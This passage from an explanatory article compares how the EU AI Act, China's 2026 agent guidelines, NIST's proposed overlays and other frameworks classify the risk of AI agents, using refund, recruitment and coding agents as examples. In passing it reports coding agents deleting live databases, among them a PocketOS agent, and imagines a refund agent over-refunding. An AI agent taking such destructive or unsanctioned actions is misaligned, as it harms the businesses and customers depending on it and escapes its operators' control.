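One of the retailer's controls could be high-risk even though the refund agent is not. The employment part of the list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. If the retailer used an AI system to judge how carefully each clerk reviewed refunds, that system would probably be high-risk. The retailer could instead count how many planted errors each clerk caught, which does not require AI.

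### Human approval doesn't change the class

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, explain how the Commission reads these rules. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version should come out by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the vendor Secure Privacy.

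Under the draft, a listed use stays high-risk when a human reviewer is added. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision. By contrast, Singapore's framework and most scoring schemes count human approval as lowering an agent's risk.

A provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or puts its name on it, can still claim an exemption for a system with a minor role. The system must do one of four things:

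- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
- prepare for an assessment without influencing its outcome

The European Commission's example of an exempt system is software that sorts school applications by the grade the pupil is applying for. Software that scores or ranks the applications would not be exempt. A listed system that profiles people, for example by predicting their reliability or performance, is never exempt.

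Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the rules either, because the draft treats linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. For example, one agent might extract facts from job applications, another compare them with the job description and a third write a shortlist. This rule is sensible because assessing tools one at a time often misses such combinations.

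General-purpose agents are harder to classify by intended use, because a buyer might use the same agent for shopping or for hiring. The classification depends largely on how the provider describes the agent. If a company markets an agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent screening job applicants. A business that buys an agent that isn't high-risk and repurposes it for a high-risk use can also take on the provider's duties.

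### Duties and dates

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to continuously identify risks and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also control the quality of its data, document the system, make it keep logs automatically, and ensure it is suitably accurate and secure. People must be able to oversee the system, and the oversight must match its risks, autonomy and context.

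The organisation using the system has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A company that builds an agent for its own use has these duties as well as the provider's.

These duties resemble good practice for any agent, but the Act sets no limit on how many errors are acceptable or how large a payment can be before somebody must approve it. Technical standards are supposed to fill in some of the detail, and a provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on how a provider manages quality, had appeared by then.

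The delay to the standards is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to start in August 2026. The dates now in force come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, including for agents that deal with people |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses |
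| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The first date already affects the retailer if it has customers in the EU. Those customers need to know that they are dealing with AI unless it's obvious, so the refund agent's emails should identify it as AI.

A private employer that starts using a recruitment agent on 1 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until the agent's design changes significantly. The exemption may not last long, because companies often replace their agents' models, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

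Other EU laws apply regardless of the agent's class. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) maps several of these laws, including those on data protection and product liability, for companies that provide agents. If the refund agent leaks a customer's address, the retailer may have broken data protection law even though the AI Act doesn't treat the agent as high-risk.

### China: stricter rules for some sectors

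China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry published guidelines for AI agents on 8 May 2026, a week after the five countries' advice. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes them as guidelines for implementing a wider national plan to spread AI through the economy. Earlier Chinese rules focused mainly on generative AI, content moderation and data, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Unlike the EU AI Act, the new guidelines treat agents as a separate subject.

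China's controls depend on the sector, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. High-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, registration with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. Users are to keep the final say and be able to see what an agent does.

The word "regulations" in that title probably makes the document sound more settled than it is. According to Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026), the government still needs to build the tiered system, along with testing and certification services for agents. The guidelines therefore look more like a plan for binding rules than rules a company could break today.

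It is also unclear how much control "the final say" would require at the retailer. If it means a person must approve every refund, the agent would save the clerks little time. If a person only has to be able to stop the agent or reverse its decisions, the retailer could comply with a stop switch and an appeals process.

### NIST: controls for types of system

NIST, the US standards institute, proposed security "overlays" for AI in August 2025. An overlay is a selection of existing security controls, adapted to a particular kind of system. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) describes separate overlays for single agents, groups of agents, generative AI, predictive AI and software developers. NIST does not regulate private companies, so they can choose whether to use its guidance.

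It makes sense to treat groups of agents differently from single agents, because agents can spread errors or permissions to one another. But the number of agents is a poor guide to the harm they can do. For example, one agent that can delete a live database is more dangerous than ten that summarise documents.

The proposed overlays focus on keeping data confidential, accurate and available. This covers a leaked record or a deleted database well. It is less suited to an agent that refunds $400 on a $40 claim, since the agent may have used the right tool with valid permission and leaked nothing.

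### Where the texts disagree

The biggest disagreement is over what to classify. That choice also affects who does the classifying.

| Text | What it classifies | Who decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-country guidance, May 2026 | Actions | The organisation using the agent | Advice |
| EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Intended uses | The provider, supervised by national authorities | Binding, with most high-risk duties from December 2027 |
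| China's guidelines, May 2026 | Sectors | The government, at least for high-risk sectors | Government policy, with binding standards planned |
| NIST's proposal, August 2025 | Types of AI system | The organisation choosing its controls | Voluntary for businesses |
| Singapore's framework, January 2026 | Use cases | The organisation using the agent | Voluntary |

The same agent can therefore count as dangerous under one text and ordinary under another. NIST's proposal is not in the next table because it matches controls to types of system without ranking uses by risk. The entries for China are rough guesses, since the detailed rules don't exist yet.

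| Agent | Five-country guidance | EU AI Act | China's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays refunds and emails customers | Not low-risk unless strict limits count | Not high-risk | Probably self-regulation |
| Ranks job applicants for a recruiter | Too sensitive on a literal reading | High-risk | Unclear |
| Writes code and can delete a live database | A person should approve the deletion | Usually not high-risk | Depends on the company's sector |
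| Sends a hospital's appointment reminders | Possibly too sensitive | Probably not high-risk | Probably strict |

The main gap in the EU's approach is its treatment of coding agents. Deletions by these agents make up much of the recorded damage, but the Act's high-risk duties would not have applied to the PocketOS agent, because writing code for a car rental business isn't a listed use. The Act is mainly meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, whereas the cyber agencies also worry about lost productivity and disrupted services.

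The recruitment agent could unfairly deny thousands of people a chance at a job, and they might never find out. An assessment that looked only at the agent's actions could miss this harm, because reading applications and writing a ranking seem harmless compared with deleting files or moving money. The EU's list covers the agent because it considers what the ranking is used for.

Classifying agents by sector is simpler for a regulator but cruder. A hospital's agent that sends reminders might face stricter rules than a retailer's agent that can open 300,000 customer records. China may avoid this problem if its detailed standards distinguish between uses within a sector.

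Governments also differ in how eager they are for businesses to adopt agents. City News Service reports that China wants 70% adoption across its major industries by 2027. The five countries' agencies advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Security agencies have good reason to be cautious, since people blame them for breaches but not for companies' missed savings, while ministries responsible for economic growth have the opposite incentive.
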